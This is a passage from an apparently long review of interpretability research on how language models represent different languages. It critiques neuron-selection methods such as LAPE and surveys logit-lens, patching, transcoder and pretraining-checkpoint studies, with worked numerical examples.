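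The finding that language is recoverable in all layers is much stronger, at least for this model. Martins and Dunn present it as a challenge to the view that middle layers are language-agnostic, though they accept that those layers may also hold content in a form shared across languages. Both are true if a state is the sum of a content part and a language part, because a classifier can then detect the language part in every layer while the content part is the same for Portuguese and Spanish.

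The model may not use the information the classifier detects. The original token vectors remain in the residual stream unless a later block cancels them. Averaging over a sentence then adds up weak traces from every token. Still, middle layers with few language-selective neurons may contain plenty of information about the input language.

### Why the lowest 1% can't shrink

The problems so far affect any single model. Comparing checkpoints from before and after training adds a more serious one for the question of whether training reduces specialisation. The standard LAPE procedure always selects the lowest-scoring 1% of neurons, so the number selected can't fall. In three of Namazifard and Galke's four models, the number of selected neurons (3,523, 4,588 and 7,373) is 1% of the model's MLP neurons.

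Take a model with 1,000 neurons and two languages. All the neurons are active on 60% of French tokens, before and after training. Their activity on English differs:

| Number of neurons | English rate before | LAPE before | English rate after | LAPE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 0.191 | 20% | 0.562 |
| 40 | 10% | 0.410 | 30% | 0.637 |
| 950 | 50% | 0.689 | 55% | 0.692 |

Every neuron has become less selective, and the first ten have changed most. But those ten still have the lowest scores, so LAPE selects the same ten neurons before and after training. Someone who looked only at the number of selected neurons, or at the overlap between the two sets, would conclude that training had no effect.

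Counts for individual languages can change, but they can also mislead. With an activation threshold of 15%, LAPE assigns the ten neurons to French alone before training and to both French and English afterwards. English therefore goes from zero neurons to ten, and the sum over languages doubles. A paper that reported this sum would show a large rise in "language-specific" neurons even though selectivity had fallen.

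If researchers recalculate the activation threshold for each checkpoint, it has the same defect as the 1% rule. The threshold is a percentile, so if training halved every activation rate, the threshold would also halve and the same neurons would pass.

### Head overlap and chance

Head overlap also depends on how many top-scoring heads are counted for each language. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads and each language's list contains its top 50. Twenty heads score 1.0 for both French and English. Another 30 score 0.9 for French and 0.1 for English, and 30 more have those scores reversed. The rest score 0.05 for both languages. The lists share 20 of 50 heads, an overlap of 40%.

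Now suppose training raises the lower score of those 60 heads from 0.1 to 0.8. Each head that mattered for one language now matters almost as much for the other. The two lists don't change, because 0.8 is still below 0.9, so the overlap remains 40%. Conversely, a tiny change in score near the bottom of a list can replace one head with another and alter the overlap.

The overlap between two languages' lists of important heads also has to be compared with chance. Two random lists of *k* heads from a total of *N* have an expected overlap of *k*/*N*. For the top 50 of 1,000, that is 5%, or 2.5 heads, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 heads. For the top 200, it is 20%. An overlap of 25% is therefore five times the chance level for the top 50 but only slightly above it for the top 200. If important heads all come from the lower half of the network, the relevant total is 500, and the chance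 level for the top 50 doubles to 10%. Heads that matter for every language raise the overlap further. Ten such heads would give any two top-50 lists an overlap of at least 20%, even if the lists shared no other heads.

### Measurements that would register a fall

The simplest remedy for LAPE is to choose both cutoffs on the base model and keep them for every later checkpoint. In the example, an entropy cutoff of 0.30 selects ten neurons before training and none afterwards. This works because fine-tuning keeps the same neurons, so neuron 512 of layer 3 in one checkpoint corresponds to neuron 512 of layer 3 in the next. It also requires measuring every checkpoint on the same texts, and on enough of them. The lowest entropy scores in a small sample of text are partly due to chance, and would rise on new text even without training. Selecting neurons on half of the texts and measuring them on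 the other half removes this effect.

A fixed cutoff is less suitable for LAHIS, the gradient-based score for heads. When training makes a model more confident, gradients can shrink throughout the network, so every head may fall below the old cutoff without becoming less specialised. Dividing each score by the total for that language would help, as would comparing the scores of all heads instead of only the top few.

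A second approach, which needs no cutoff, is to compare the entropy of all neurons before and after. An average isn't enough, because most neurons in the example were already close to the maximum, so the mean rises only from 0.673 to 0.689. The change is obvious in the low tail, where the lowest 1% go from 0.191 to 0.562. Verma and colleagues plotted entropy distributions for native and romanised text, but only for neurons that LAPE had already selected. A comparison of checkpoints should also include the unselected neurons.

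Neither approach shows whether the model depends less on the neurons after training. To find out, researchers would need to deactivate the same neurons in both checkpoints and measure the loss on the same texts in every language. For example, deactivating the base model's French neurons might raise the loss by 0.50 on French and 0.02 on English. If the increases after training are 0.20 and 0.15, the neurons have become much less specific to French. If they are 0.20 and 0.01, the model depends on the neurons less, but they still affect French almost exclusively.

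As in any deactivation test, the random neurons used for comparison should match the selected ones in layer and activation rate. Researchers would also need to select French neurons again after training and deactivate those, since the model may have moved the same function to other neurons. If deactivating the new set damages French as much, and English as little, as deactivating the old set did in the base model, then training has only changed which neurons are specialised.

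## Evidence of shared content from decoding, patching and feature tracing

To find out whether a model encodes "house" and *maison* in the same way, researchers have to examine what its internal states contain, because even a perfect count of language-selective neurons wouldn't show this. They decode the states into words, move them from a run in one language into a run in another, or break them into features and follow each feature's effect through the layers.

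### Reading intermediate states as words

The *logit lens* applies the model's last step early. It takes the state after an earlier layer $\ell$ and puts it straight through the output matrix $W_U$:

$$P_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U\big)$$

The result is roughly the word the model would have produced if it had stopped at that layer. This works, to the extent it does, because every layer adds to the same residual stream.

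In 2024, Wendler and colleagues applied the lens to Llama-2 on prompts such as one asking for the Chinese translation of French *fleur* ("flower"). In the middle layers, the lens often gave the English word, although the task involved no English. The Chinese word replaced it only near the final layer.

Schut and colleagues did the same for longer texts and newer models. For instance, when Llama-3.1 70B continued the Dutch *Ze telen hun eigen* ("They grow their own") with *groenten*, they checked whether "vegetables" had appeared in an earlier layer. Of the models they compared, Gemma-2 27B had the largest share of words whose English equivalent appeared earlier. The share was smaller in Aya-23 35B, and they suggest this is because it had more multilingual training data.

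### Thinking in English, or near it

Schut and colleagues interpret these words as evidence of an English-centred space, while Wendler and colleagues propose a common space that lies closer to English than to other languages. They also found that this common space is partly at right angles to the directions that represent words, so the lens can't detect everything in it.

A small example shows how the lens could give English words in a space that is mostly neutral. Each state in the example has three numbers, for the content "flower", for English and for Chinese. The output vector is (1, 1, 0) for the token "flower" and (1, 0, 1) for the Chinese word 花. A middle-layer state of (10, 2, 0) then gives "flower" a score of 12 and 花 a score of 10. If these were the only tokens, the lens would give "flower" a probability of 88%, although the content part of the state is five times as large as the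 English part. Later layers might add 6 in the Chinese direction, which would raise the score of 花 to 16 and its probability to 98%. The content part stays at 10 throughout, so the model reaches 花 without having to translate an English word.

Translating through actual English words should also cause mistakes when an English word has two meanings. French uses *rive* for a river bank and *banque* for a financial bank. If the middle layers held only the English word "bank", a model translating from French into Chinese would regularly confuse the two. Current models rarely do, so the middle layers must contain more than an English word.

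Schut and colleagues also have evidence from steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's state to push its text, for example, towards a topic. Vectors computed from English text worked better than vectors computed from the language the model was writing in. This intervention supports shared content, since a direction found in English had the intended effect in other languages. The advantage of English is harder to interpret, because a model has usually seen far more English than any other language and English text may therefore give a cleaner estimate of a direction that all the languages use.

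### Patching between languages

Activation patching, which Lasnier and colleagues used to find language heads, can test more directly whether a model holds the same content in the same place for two languages. Researchers save part of the model's internal state while it processes a question in one language, then insert it while the model processes the same question in another. If the saved part contains the same content in both languages, the swap should make little difference.

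Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, did this with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Their questions take two steps, such as "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper?", where the model has to get from Harper to Canada and from Canada to Ottawa. They patched the MLP blocks and the attention blocks separately, one layer at a time, at the last token before the answer. To measure the effect, they compared the probabilities of the next word before the swap (*P*) and after it (*Q*):

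$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the swap changes nothing. Five languages give 20 ordered pairs, each with a curve across the model's 80 layers. For the MLP blocks, the curves nearly coincide, with an average correlation of 0.989 in Llama and 0.936 in Qwen. They stay near zero at first, climb steeply after about layer 60 and spike in the last layer. The attention curves agree less, and the gaps between them widen from the middle layers onwards. Kim and colleagues conclude that the MLP blocks store facts independently of language, while attention moves information differently for each pair.

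The curves are weak evidence for the first half of that conclusion, because KL divergence measures the size of a change, not its direction. If a model splits its probability evenly between the right answer and one wrong answer, a swap that raises the right answer to 90% and a swap that lowers it to 10% both have a KL divergence of 0.51. Kim and colleagues also measured direction, as the change in the score of the model's original top answer. On that measure, the average correlation between MLP curves was only 0.02 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

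Swapping MLP blocks had a large effect in the last layers. If the blocks held the same content in every language, swapping them should also have had little effect. The last layers choose words in the output language, so the common shape probably reflects a block's position in the network more than shared facts. The flat stretch before layer 60 is equally compatible with shared content and with one block at one token having little influence on the answer.

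### Heads that carry the intermediate answer

Kim and colleagues then looked for *bridge routing heads*, which carry the intermediate answer (Canada) forward to the point where the model writes the final one. They calculated every head's LAHIS on three kinds of question and combined the results:

$$\mathrm{BRS}(h) = z(I_{\text{first step}}) + z(I_{\text{both steps}}) - z(I_{\text{second step}})$$

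Here *z* puts the three sets of scores on a common scale. The second-step question names Canada and asks for its capital, so a head that only helps recall capitals loses as much on the third term as it gains on the second.

Kim and colleagues put the heads that ranked highly in all five languages into a general pool. After they tested each head by deactivating it, the pool contained 70 of the 5,120 heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen. They set these heads aside and selected others for each language except English, ending with 8 to 31 per language in Llama and 28 to 87 in Qwen. They call the lists for different languages nearly mutually exclusive, since the average Jaccard similarity was 0.017 in Llama and 0.057 in Qwen.

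The overlap is small but well above chance. In Qwen, the Korean list has 87 heads and the Chinese list has 38, and their similarity of 0.097 means they share 11. Two random lists of those sizes would share fewer than one on average.

The lists also depend on a lenient final filter. It inserts the state of a head's whole layer into a second prompt that makes the model describe that state, and keeps the head if the intermediate answer appears in at least one trial. When Kim and colleagues required three successes, Llama's four lists shrank from 59 heads to 14, 13 of them from the Japanese list. It is unclear how many separate heads each language has, especially in Llama.

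The evidence for the shared heads is much firmer. Replacing their outputs with average values raised the loss on the correct answer by 0.84 to 2.07 nats, against at most 0.053 for random heads from the same layers. Replacing a language's own heads raised it by 0.08 to 0.33 in Llama and 0.50 to 0.93 in Qwen. (Kim and colleagues don't report what removing the Korean heads does to Chinese, so the language lists are evidence of selectivity only.)

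Strengthening the shared heads can correct mistakes. Kim and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language, and doubled the output of the general pool of shared heads. This corrected between 37% and 52% of the answers in Llama, depending on the language, and between 12% and 35% in Qwen. Doubling random heads corrected an average of 10% and 5%, respectively. The models had already answered each single step correctly in the same language, so they weren't missing the facts. However, doubling the general pool also made more than a tenth of the previously correct answers wrong.

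### Shared facts and misdirected attention

*Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) offers an explanation for such mistakes. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country where the actress Anna Faris holds citizenship. The model answered "Washington" in English but "Toronto" in Italian, apparently because it had identified her as Canadian.

To find the parts responsible, they used *attribution patching*, which estimates the effect of a swap from a gradient:

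$$A(n) \approx \nabla_{a_n(x_c)}\mathrm{Metric} \cdot \big(a_n(x_r) - a_n(x_c)\big)$$

The term in brackets is the difference in a part's activation between the correct run ($x_r$) and the incorrect run ($x_c$). The gradient estimates how much that difference affects the answer. Like LAHIS, this method needs only one backward pass but assumes the effect is linear.

Sun and colleagues found some neurons that responded to the United States in English, Chinese and Arabic text. Seven of the ten most important attention heads were also the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. They conclude that the languages share the facts, and that mistakes arise when a shared head picks up the wrong fact. In their example, the same head draws on the "America" neurons in English and on the "Canada" neurons in Italian.

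Amplifying the "America" neurons tenfold and pushing the "Canada" neurons in the opposite direction made the model answer "Washington" in Italian. The later layers can evidently use these neurons when the model processes Italian, which is good evidence of shared content. But an intervention this strong could correct the answer whatever had caused the mistake, so the result doesn't show that attention was at fault.

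Their case for attention rests more on a training experiment. Training only the 40 most important heads on 2,000 Japanese examples raised average accuracy across eight languages from 15.3% to 18.6%, and accuracy rose in all eight. Training 100 other heads, which were the lowest-ranked judging by the label in their results, raised the average to 17.6%. About two thirds of the gain therefore didn't require training the heads that supposedly cause the mistakes.

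A result from Kim and colleagues gives the explanation some support. The outputs of their general heads were almost equally large on questions the models got right and wrong, differing by about 1%, so the heads may be passing on the wrong content when a model fails. Both studies used versions of the same 82,020 questions, so they are less independent than they look.

### Ways into the common space and out of it

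The entry and exit neurons that Tezuka and Inoue call *transfer neurons* may convert each language into the common form and back. The exit neurons, especially those with the strongest effect, were more language-selective than the entry neurons. The top 100 exit neurons for Japanese scored 0.40 on a selectivity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for the top 1,000.

Languages also shared more entry neurons than exit neurons. In Llama-3 8B, Japanese and Dutch shared about 560 of the 1,000 highest-scoring entry neurons, compared with about 370 of the exit neurons. This would be expected if all languages enter the same space and each leaves it for a different one. However, the method partly produces this difference, because English sentences supplied half of each entry target.

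Tezuka and Inoue tested whether the model needs the entry neurons by deactivating them and asking it simple factual questions. The table covers questions on which the model scored above 0.5 before deactivation, where the score measures overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1.

| | Dutch | Italian | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Change with entry neurons off | −0.41 | −0.49 | −0.15 | −0.06 |
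| Change with random neurons off | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The damage is real, but it was smallest for Japanese and Korean, which is odd because their states start furthest from the English ones and so should depend most on neurons that move them closer. Perhaps these neurons also do something more general that matters for European languages. Testing English would help, because English inputs should hardly need to be moved into a space that Tezuka and Inoue define as English. They also studied only MLP neurons, so their results leave out any part that attention heads play in the conversion.

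### Following features through the layers

A *transcoder* breaks the work of the MLP blocks into sparse features, much as a sparse autoencoder does for a state. It learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. As *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training them, explains, a standard transcoder predicts a layer's output from features in that layer alone. A *cross-layer transcoder* lets features from earlier layers contribute too:

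$$z_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell} h_\ell + b_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}) \qquad\qquad \hat m_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the input to the MLP block in layer $\ell$, $z_\ell$ holds the features, and $\hat m_{\ell'}$ is the predicted output of the block in layer $\ell'$. A feature that acts on ten later layers then appears once instead of ten times, so its effects are easier to trace. Researchers draw these effects as an *attribution graph*, where each link represents the estimated contribution of one feature to another or to the next word.

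In 2025, Anthropic used this method on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One test asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers classed 27 features in the main graphs as multilingual, and 20 of them were active on all three prompts. Only ten were influential enough to appear in all three graphs, so the model's route to the answer was similar but not identical across the three languages.

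The researchers then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. In all three cases, the model responded with a synonym in the right language. This is close to the strict test of a shared representation, because the French and Chinese runs used the English features without conversion. But the researchers had to set the new features to six times their normal strength, so the graphs probably leave out part of the mechanism.

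Models that share no weights don't pass this test. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* found that the states of separate English, French and Chinese models matched only after a rotation fitted on half of the sentences. Even then, the average correlation peaked at about 0.15 above that of untrained models. Finding similar arrangements of meaning is therefore a much weaker result than finding vectors that can be moved from one language to another.

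To measure sharing more broadly, Anthropic also recorded which features were active on paragraphs and on their translations. It used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline, which helps to exclude features that are active on almost any text. The overlap was highest in the middle layers and low in the earliest and latest layers. It was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, most noticeably between Chinese and the two European languages. This suggests that larger models share more features across languages, although a comparison of two models with separately trained transcoders can't establish a trend.

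However, the multilingual features for "large" often had a stronger direct effect on English words than on French or Chinese ones, which depended more on additional language-specific features. This would also explain the logit-lens results. If a multilingual feature's output vector promotes English words more strongly, decoding it early will give an English word even though the feature is used for every language. In this model, at least, the evidence favours Wendler and colleagues' interpretation.

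Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested whether a shared space requires English in the training data. They trained small 12-layer models on five languages, with between 20% and 90% English, and another model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. For each feature, they calculated an entropy across languages, similar to LAPE. In every mixture, including the one without English, the features were most multilingual in the middle layers.

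A common space can therefore form without English, at least in small models. The entropy alone shows only that the same features are active in several languages. Depth also seems to matter, because Harrasse and colleagues found no such peak in their four-layer models, although they call the common space a property of the architecture. Their graphs also show the first layers reassembling Arabic words from fragments, which supports the idea that tokenisation creates some of the specialised work in early layers.

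Attribution graphs treat each head's attention weights as fixed, so they don't capture how features change where heads attend. In Anthropic's example, the "opposite" features affect the answer partly in this way. The method therefore can't readily test whether mistakes come from misdirected attention.

### Changing the language and keeping the content

If language-specialised parts only convert content into and out of a common form, swapping them should change the language of an answer but not its meaning. Anthropic's researchers replaced the early features that detect the prompt's language, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the equivalent answer in the new language. Sun and colleagues activated the Chinese-specific neurons in their circuits and suppressed the Italian-specific ones, and the model answered an Italian question correctly in Chinese.

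Harrasse and colleagues intervened near the end of the network, where a few features are active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language. Replacing one language's features with another's made the right word in the new language much more likely, but making it the top choice usually required further adjustments. These features resemble the neurons that LAPE selects. The dominant language again had fewer of them, which fits the view that English is the default output.

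The three experiments show that a model can have language-specialised parts and still share content across languages, because those parts can translate into and out of a common representation. All three used short prompts, so they don't show that all the information a model has learned is shared.

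## Pretraining: how specialisation changes as a model learns and between model generations

A finished model can contain both language-specialised parts and shared content, but researchers can't tell from it which developed first. They therefore study checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Checkpoints from one run have the same tokeniser, data mixture and training objective, so differences between them come from the training in between. Much of this work uses BLOOM because its developers trained it on 46 natural languages and released its checkpoints.

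### Concept neurons in BLOOM

*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* follows 200 word meanings, such as "earthquake" and "joy", through the pretraining of BLOOM-560M. For each meaning, the researchers collected 100 to 1,000 English sentences that contain it and 1,000 that don't, then machine-translated them all. They ran each checkpoint on the sentences and recorded every MLP neuron's highest activation in each sentence.

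They scored the neurons with average precision, which Kojima and colleagues had used to find language-selective neurons. Here it measures how well a neuron's values separate sentences about earthquakes from other sentences in the same language. A neuron can therefore be an "expert" on earthquakes in Spanish, in Chinese or in both.

Each concept has one list of scores per language, with a score for every neuron. The correlation between the Spanish and Chinese lists for earthquakes, for example, is high if the neurons that detect earthquakes well in Spanish also tend to do so in Chinese. Mutual information measures how much knowing a neuron's score in one language reduces uncertainty about its score in the other, even if the relationship isn't linear. The overlap, as before, is the share of the 500 highest-scoring neurons that two languages have in common.

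The correlations rose clearly between steps 1,000 and 100,000, then barely changed up to step 400,000. Mutual information and overlap followed a similar course. The final overlap of one sixth means two languages share about 83 of their 500 neurons. BLOOM-560M has roughly 100,000 MLP neurons, so two random lists of 500 would share two or three. Some of the overlap may come from names and numerals that stay the same in translation, but every checkpoint was tested on the same sentences, so this can't easily explain the rise.

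The distribution of experts across layers also changed during training. At step 1,000, they were concentrated in the first layer, where they probably responded to particular words. In later checkpoints, the overlap between languages was highest in layers 10 to 17 of 24.

Over the same period, the language of a text became harder to identify from the model's states. The researchers trained a classifier to do this using the state at one random token. At step 1,000, it did well in every layer. At step 400,000, its accuracy was only 57% in the first layer, and it dipped again in the middle layers before recovering near the output. Martins and Dunn's classifier did well in every layer of a finished Llama model, but it used averages over whole sentences instead of single tokens.

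In the most direct test, the researchers took the 500 "earthquake" neurons found with Spanish text, fixed them at their typical values for earthquake sentences and let the model write without a prompt. The model wrote mainly in Spanish at step 10,000 but mostly in English at step 400,000, including a passage about strong earthquakes in Japan. Neurons selected on Spanish text could evidently influence what the model wrote in English, which is better evidence of shared content than overlap alone. However, the researchers systematically measured only the language of these texts, and used examples to show that the content matched the concept.

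They attribute the trend to *compression*. A model with limited capacity can't keep a separate encoding of every concept for each language, so it eventually merges encodings that share a meaning, such as those of "house", *casa* and *Haus*. This would explain why languages come to share neurons although the training objective doesn't require it, and why they do so only after a language-specific phase.

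The timing fits the compression explanation, but the researchers didn't vary the model's capacity while keeping everything else the same. They found the same trends in BLOOM-7B1, which is more than ten times as large. If limited capacity drives the merging, a larger model trained on the same text should share less or start sharing later. But in Anthropic's comparison of two Claude models, the larger one shared more. This doesn't rule compression out, because even a large model is small compared with its training text, but rising overlap is weak evidence for it.

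### Selective neurons can multiply while languages stay aligned

In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) found that language-selective neurons became more common during pretraining, although one might expect them to become rarer if languages merge. They trained four models of 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 200 billion tokens, four fifths of them English and the rest Finnish. Pairs of translated sentences made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the training data.

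They scored neurons for each language by average precision and counted those above fixed cutoffs. This count could change during training, whereas LAPE always selects the lowest-scoring 1% of neurons. The number of language-selective neurons dropped quickly at the start, then rose in all four models until training ended, with no sign of levelling off.

English and Finnish nevertheless became aligned early. Leino and Tiedemann measured this with projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis, which finds directions in the English and Finnish states that vary together across translated sentences. In the middle layers of the finished models, the score was about 0.7, far above the scores for an untrained model or shuffled sentence pairs. The score had already risen after 5,000 of about 95,000 steps. It doesn't change under linear transformations such as rotations, so a high score doesn't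 mean the two languages use the same vectors.

Another test comes closer to showing that. Leino and Tiedemann gave the models the openings of English stories and added a fixed vector, calculated from English and Finnish sentences, to the state at every token. The models continued in almost perfect Finnish. Another language model rated how well the continuations fitted the stories on a scale from 1 to 4. They scored 2.2 to 2.5, compared with 2.9 to 3.0 when the openings were in Finnish. The models could therefore change language while keeping part of the content.

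The number of Finnish-selective neurons also differed between models that were about equally well aligned at the end of training. The model trained without translated pairs had 496 neurons with an average precision of at least 0.9 for Finnish, while the other three had between 398 and 437. This difference may be noise, because the count didn't fall steadily as the share of pairs increased and there was only one run per setting. The rise during training is much clearer, and it led Leino and Tiedemann to question whether the number of language-selective neurons measures alignment at all.

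Their result is compatible with the one from BLOOM if the two changes happen in different layers. The most selective neurons were mainly in the first and last few layers, while BLOOM's shared concept neurons were in the middle. More neurons near the output could keep specialising in Finnish word endings long after "house" and *talo* had come to share neurons in the middle layers. But Leino and Tiedemann report the growth only for the whole network, so this explanation still needs to be tested.

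By contrast, the older study *Converging to a Lingua Franca* (2024) found that the number of key neurons for each language falls during training. It also found that activity comes to depend more on meaning and less on language. Deactivating the key neurons severely damaged the model's performance in the corresponding languages. Perhaps fewer neurons become essential to a language while more become correlated with it. Applying both selection methods to the same checkpoints would test this.

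Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed features instead of neurons. They trained a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the states of several checkpoints from one common set of features. For each feature *i*, they estimated the effect of removing it on the model's choice of the correct verb form. They then calculated what share of the total effect belonged to checkpoint *c*:

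$$\mathrm{RelIE}_{i,c} = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_{i,c}|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_{i,c'}|}$$

A feature with shares of 0.00, 0.18 and 0.82 across three checkpoints matters mostly at the last one. In BLOOM-1B, accuracy on verb agreement jumped within the first 6 billion training tokens and levelled off after 55 billion, but the model's internal states continued to change until training ended at 341 billion. Bayazit and colleagues report that features for particular tokens and languages gradually gave way to more universal ones. They present this as a qualitative observation, based on the ten most influential features for each checkpoint and task. They looked only at the middle layer, where one would expect the most sharing.

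### A late collapse that may be an error

In two BLOOM models, specialisation appeared to return late in training. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (Wang, Minervini and Ponti, 2024) identified the 50 entries of the residual stream (not MLP neurons) that revealed most about a grammatical property, such as singular or plural, in each language. These sets of entries overlapped substantially between languages for most of training, but the overlap almost vanished at step 600,000 in the 560M model and at step 400,000 in the 1.1B model.

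At both points, the models had also become worse at English, which looks more like general damage than a return to separate languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the checkpoints might be faulty, and *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* excludes two checkpoints of BLOOM-560M because they appear to be corrupted.

The collapse also affects the evidence for their main claim, that overlap correlates with cross-lingual transfer. In the 560M model, average overlap had a correlation of 0.81 with transfer on a sentence-relation task and 0.94 on labelling parts of speech. But these figures come from only six usable checkpoints, and a single checkpoint where both measures collapse can produce a high correlation by itself. In the 1.7B model, which had no collapse, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.26 and not statistically significant. Comparing individual language pairs gave more reliable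 correlations, between 0.53 and 0.72 across the three models. Overlap rose throughout training only in the 1.7B model, and its four checkpoints are little evidence of a steady trend.

### Shared neurons in newer models

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, compared 20 finished models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. They selected each language's set of neurons, $N_\ell$, with Zhao and colleagues' method (PLND), which covers attention as well as MLP blocks, using a threshold $\sigma$ as the cutoff for a neuron's effect.

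Neurons in all six sets are *shared*. The *exclusive* neurons of a language are the rest of its set. The shared neuron ratio divides the number of shared neurons by the average number of exclusive ones:

$$N_{\text{shared}} = \bigcap_{\ell} N_\ell \qquad\qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{|N_{\text{shared}}|}{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{\ell} |N_\ell \setminus N_{\text{shared}}|}$$

Among models of similar size, the ratio rose from one generation to the next, for example from Qwen1.5-7B to Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Within these groups, its average correlation with scores on multilingual knowledge and maths tests was 0.92.

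That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. With only three models, two unrelated quantities will have a correlation of at least 0.92, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. Newer models also tend to be better at most things, so almost any property that changes steadily with release date will correlate with multilingual ability.

The definition of "exclusive" is also a problem, because a neuron that matters for every language except Swahili counts as exclusive to each of the other five. If a newer model learns Swahili better and uses such a neuron for that language too, the neuron counts as shared, and the ratio rises even though no separate encodings have merged. Older models are often weak in Swahili and Thai, so this could explain part of the link between the ratio and multilingual ability.

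Chen and colleagues also deactivated the two kinds of neuron and compared the increase in perplexity per neuron. In early models such as LLaMA-1 and Qwen1.5, the increases were similar. In Qwen2.5, the increase was often several orders of magnitude larger for shared neurons, which they interpret as a sign of abstract thought independent of language. Deactivating an equal number of random neurons made little difference.

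But perplexity grows exponentially with loss, which exaggerates the contrast between exclusive and shared neurons. Suppose a model starts with a perplexity of 10, and that deactivating exclusive neurons adds 1 nat of loss while deactivating the same number of shared ones adds 5. Perplexity then rises by about 17 in the first case and 1,474 in the second, which is 86 times as much, although the added loss is only 5 times as large. Deactivating neurons that keep the network stable on any input would also do great damage in all six languages, even if those neurons encoded nothing abstract.

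To test their interpretation, Chen and colleagues continued training three Llama models on general text in several languages, changing only the selected neurons. They expected models with highly developed shared neurons to benefit mainly from training the exclusive ones. But training exclusive neurons raised average maths accuracy by about the same amount in all three models: 4.0 points in Llama-3.1 8B, which had a high score for the importance of shared neurons, 3.6 in the 3B model, which had a medium score, and 4.2 in the 1B model, which had a low one.

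A comparison between generations can't isolate what caused the ratio to rise. Meta trained Llama-2 on about 2 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on more than 15 trillion, and gave Llama-3 a vocabulary four times as large. Either change could affect how many neurons the languages share. Newer models also differ in the scale of their internal states. At the same threshold $\sigma$, a model with larger states throughout will have more neurons that exceed the threshold in all languages. The study is evidence that newer models have a larger common core by this measure, but it doesn't establish that a larger core makes them better at languages.

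### Varying the languages themselves

Researchers can isolate causes by training small models on invented languages. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum, Filippova and colleagues, 2025) did this with facts about when and where people were born and died. Each of the two "languages" was a set of sentence templates with its own words, but names, cities and years were written the same way in both. Most facts appeared in only one language during training, and the researchers tested whether the model could recall them in the other.

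All the models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. To explain the difference, Blum and colleagues calculated a language unification score:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathrm{sim}(X, Y)}{\mathrm{sim}(X, X)}\right]$$

Here *X* and *Y* are the model's states for the same fact in the two languages, and "sim" is their average cosine similarity. Dividing by the similarity within one language corrects for states that are all close together. The score had a correlation of 0.97 with recall across languages. Some of this correlation comes from the share of facts that the models saw in both languages, which also strongly affected recall.

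Blum and colleagues then changed the data to find out why languages stay separate. In one experiment, they added the same number of new facts in two versions, one that evened out how often each city or year appeared in the two languages and one that widened the existing differences. Recall across languages was worst when the language was a good clue to the answer, for example when Spanish texts mentioned Spanish cities more often.

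The experiments also varied how easy it was to tell the languages apart. Two sets of models read the same sentences letter by letter, but one set saw the second language's templates in capitals. Recall was consistently better when both languages were in lower case. Because the content was the same, this is strong evidence that an obvious difference in script can keep the languages' encodings separate. It may also help explain why languages with their own scripts have so many selective neurons.

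Compression doesn't explain these differences well. Giving the models ten times as many facts to store should have increased the pressure to merge encodings, but it didn't improve recall across languages. The models may still have had spare capacity. Training for ten times as long didn't help either. Blum and colleagues conclude that an early phase determines whether the model unifies the languages. But BLOOM's concept neurons became more shared after an early language-specific phase, so this separation evidently isn't always permanent in a larger model trained on natural text.

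### When a shared space isn't enough

Names and cities with the same spelling gave Blum and colleagues' models a direct link between languages. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) removed every such link in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*. They trained one-layer transformers on *modular* arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 112, which wraps around so that 112 + 1 gives 0. The two "languages" they used had no tokens in common, and no example mixed the languages or translated between them.

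They asked whether the equations alone determine which numbers in the two languages correspond. With the numbers 0 to 4, added modulo 5, the correct dictionary between the languages fits every sum, but so does one that pairs each number with its double. The second dictionary turns 1 + 3 = 4 into 2 + 1 = 3, which is also correct, so addition can't show which dictionary is right.

In general, a dictionary fits addition if it changes the numbers being added by $\sigma$ and the answers by $\tau$, where

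$$\sigma(x) = kx + \delta \qquad\qquad \tau(x) = kx + 2\delta$$

and *k* isn't zero. For 113 numbers, there are 12,656 such dictionaries, and no answer keeps its identity in all of them. Subtraction cancels the shift $\delta$, so zero always stays zero as an answer, while other numbers can still change places. Taking the larger of two numbers rules out everything but the correct dictionary, because doubling turns "the larger of 1 and 3 is 3" into "the larger of 2 and 1 is 1".

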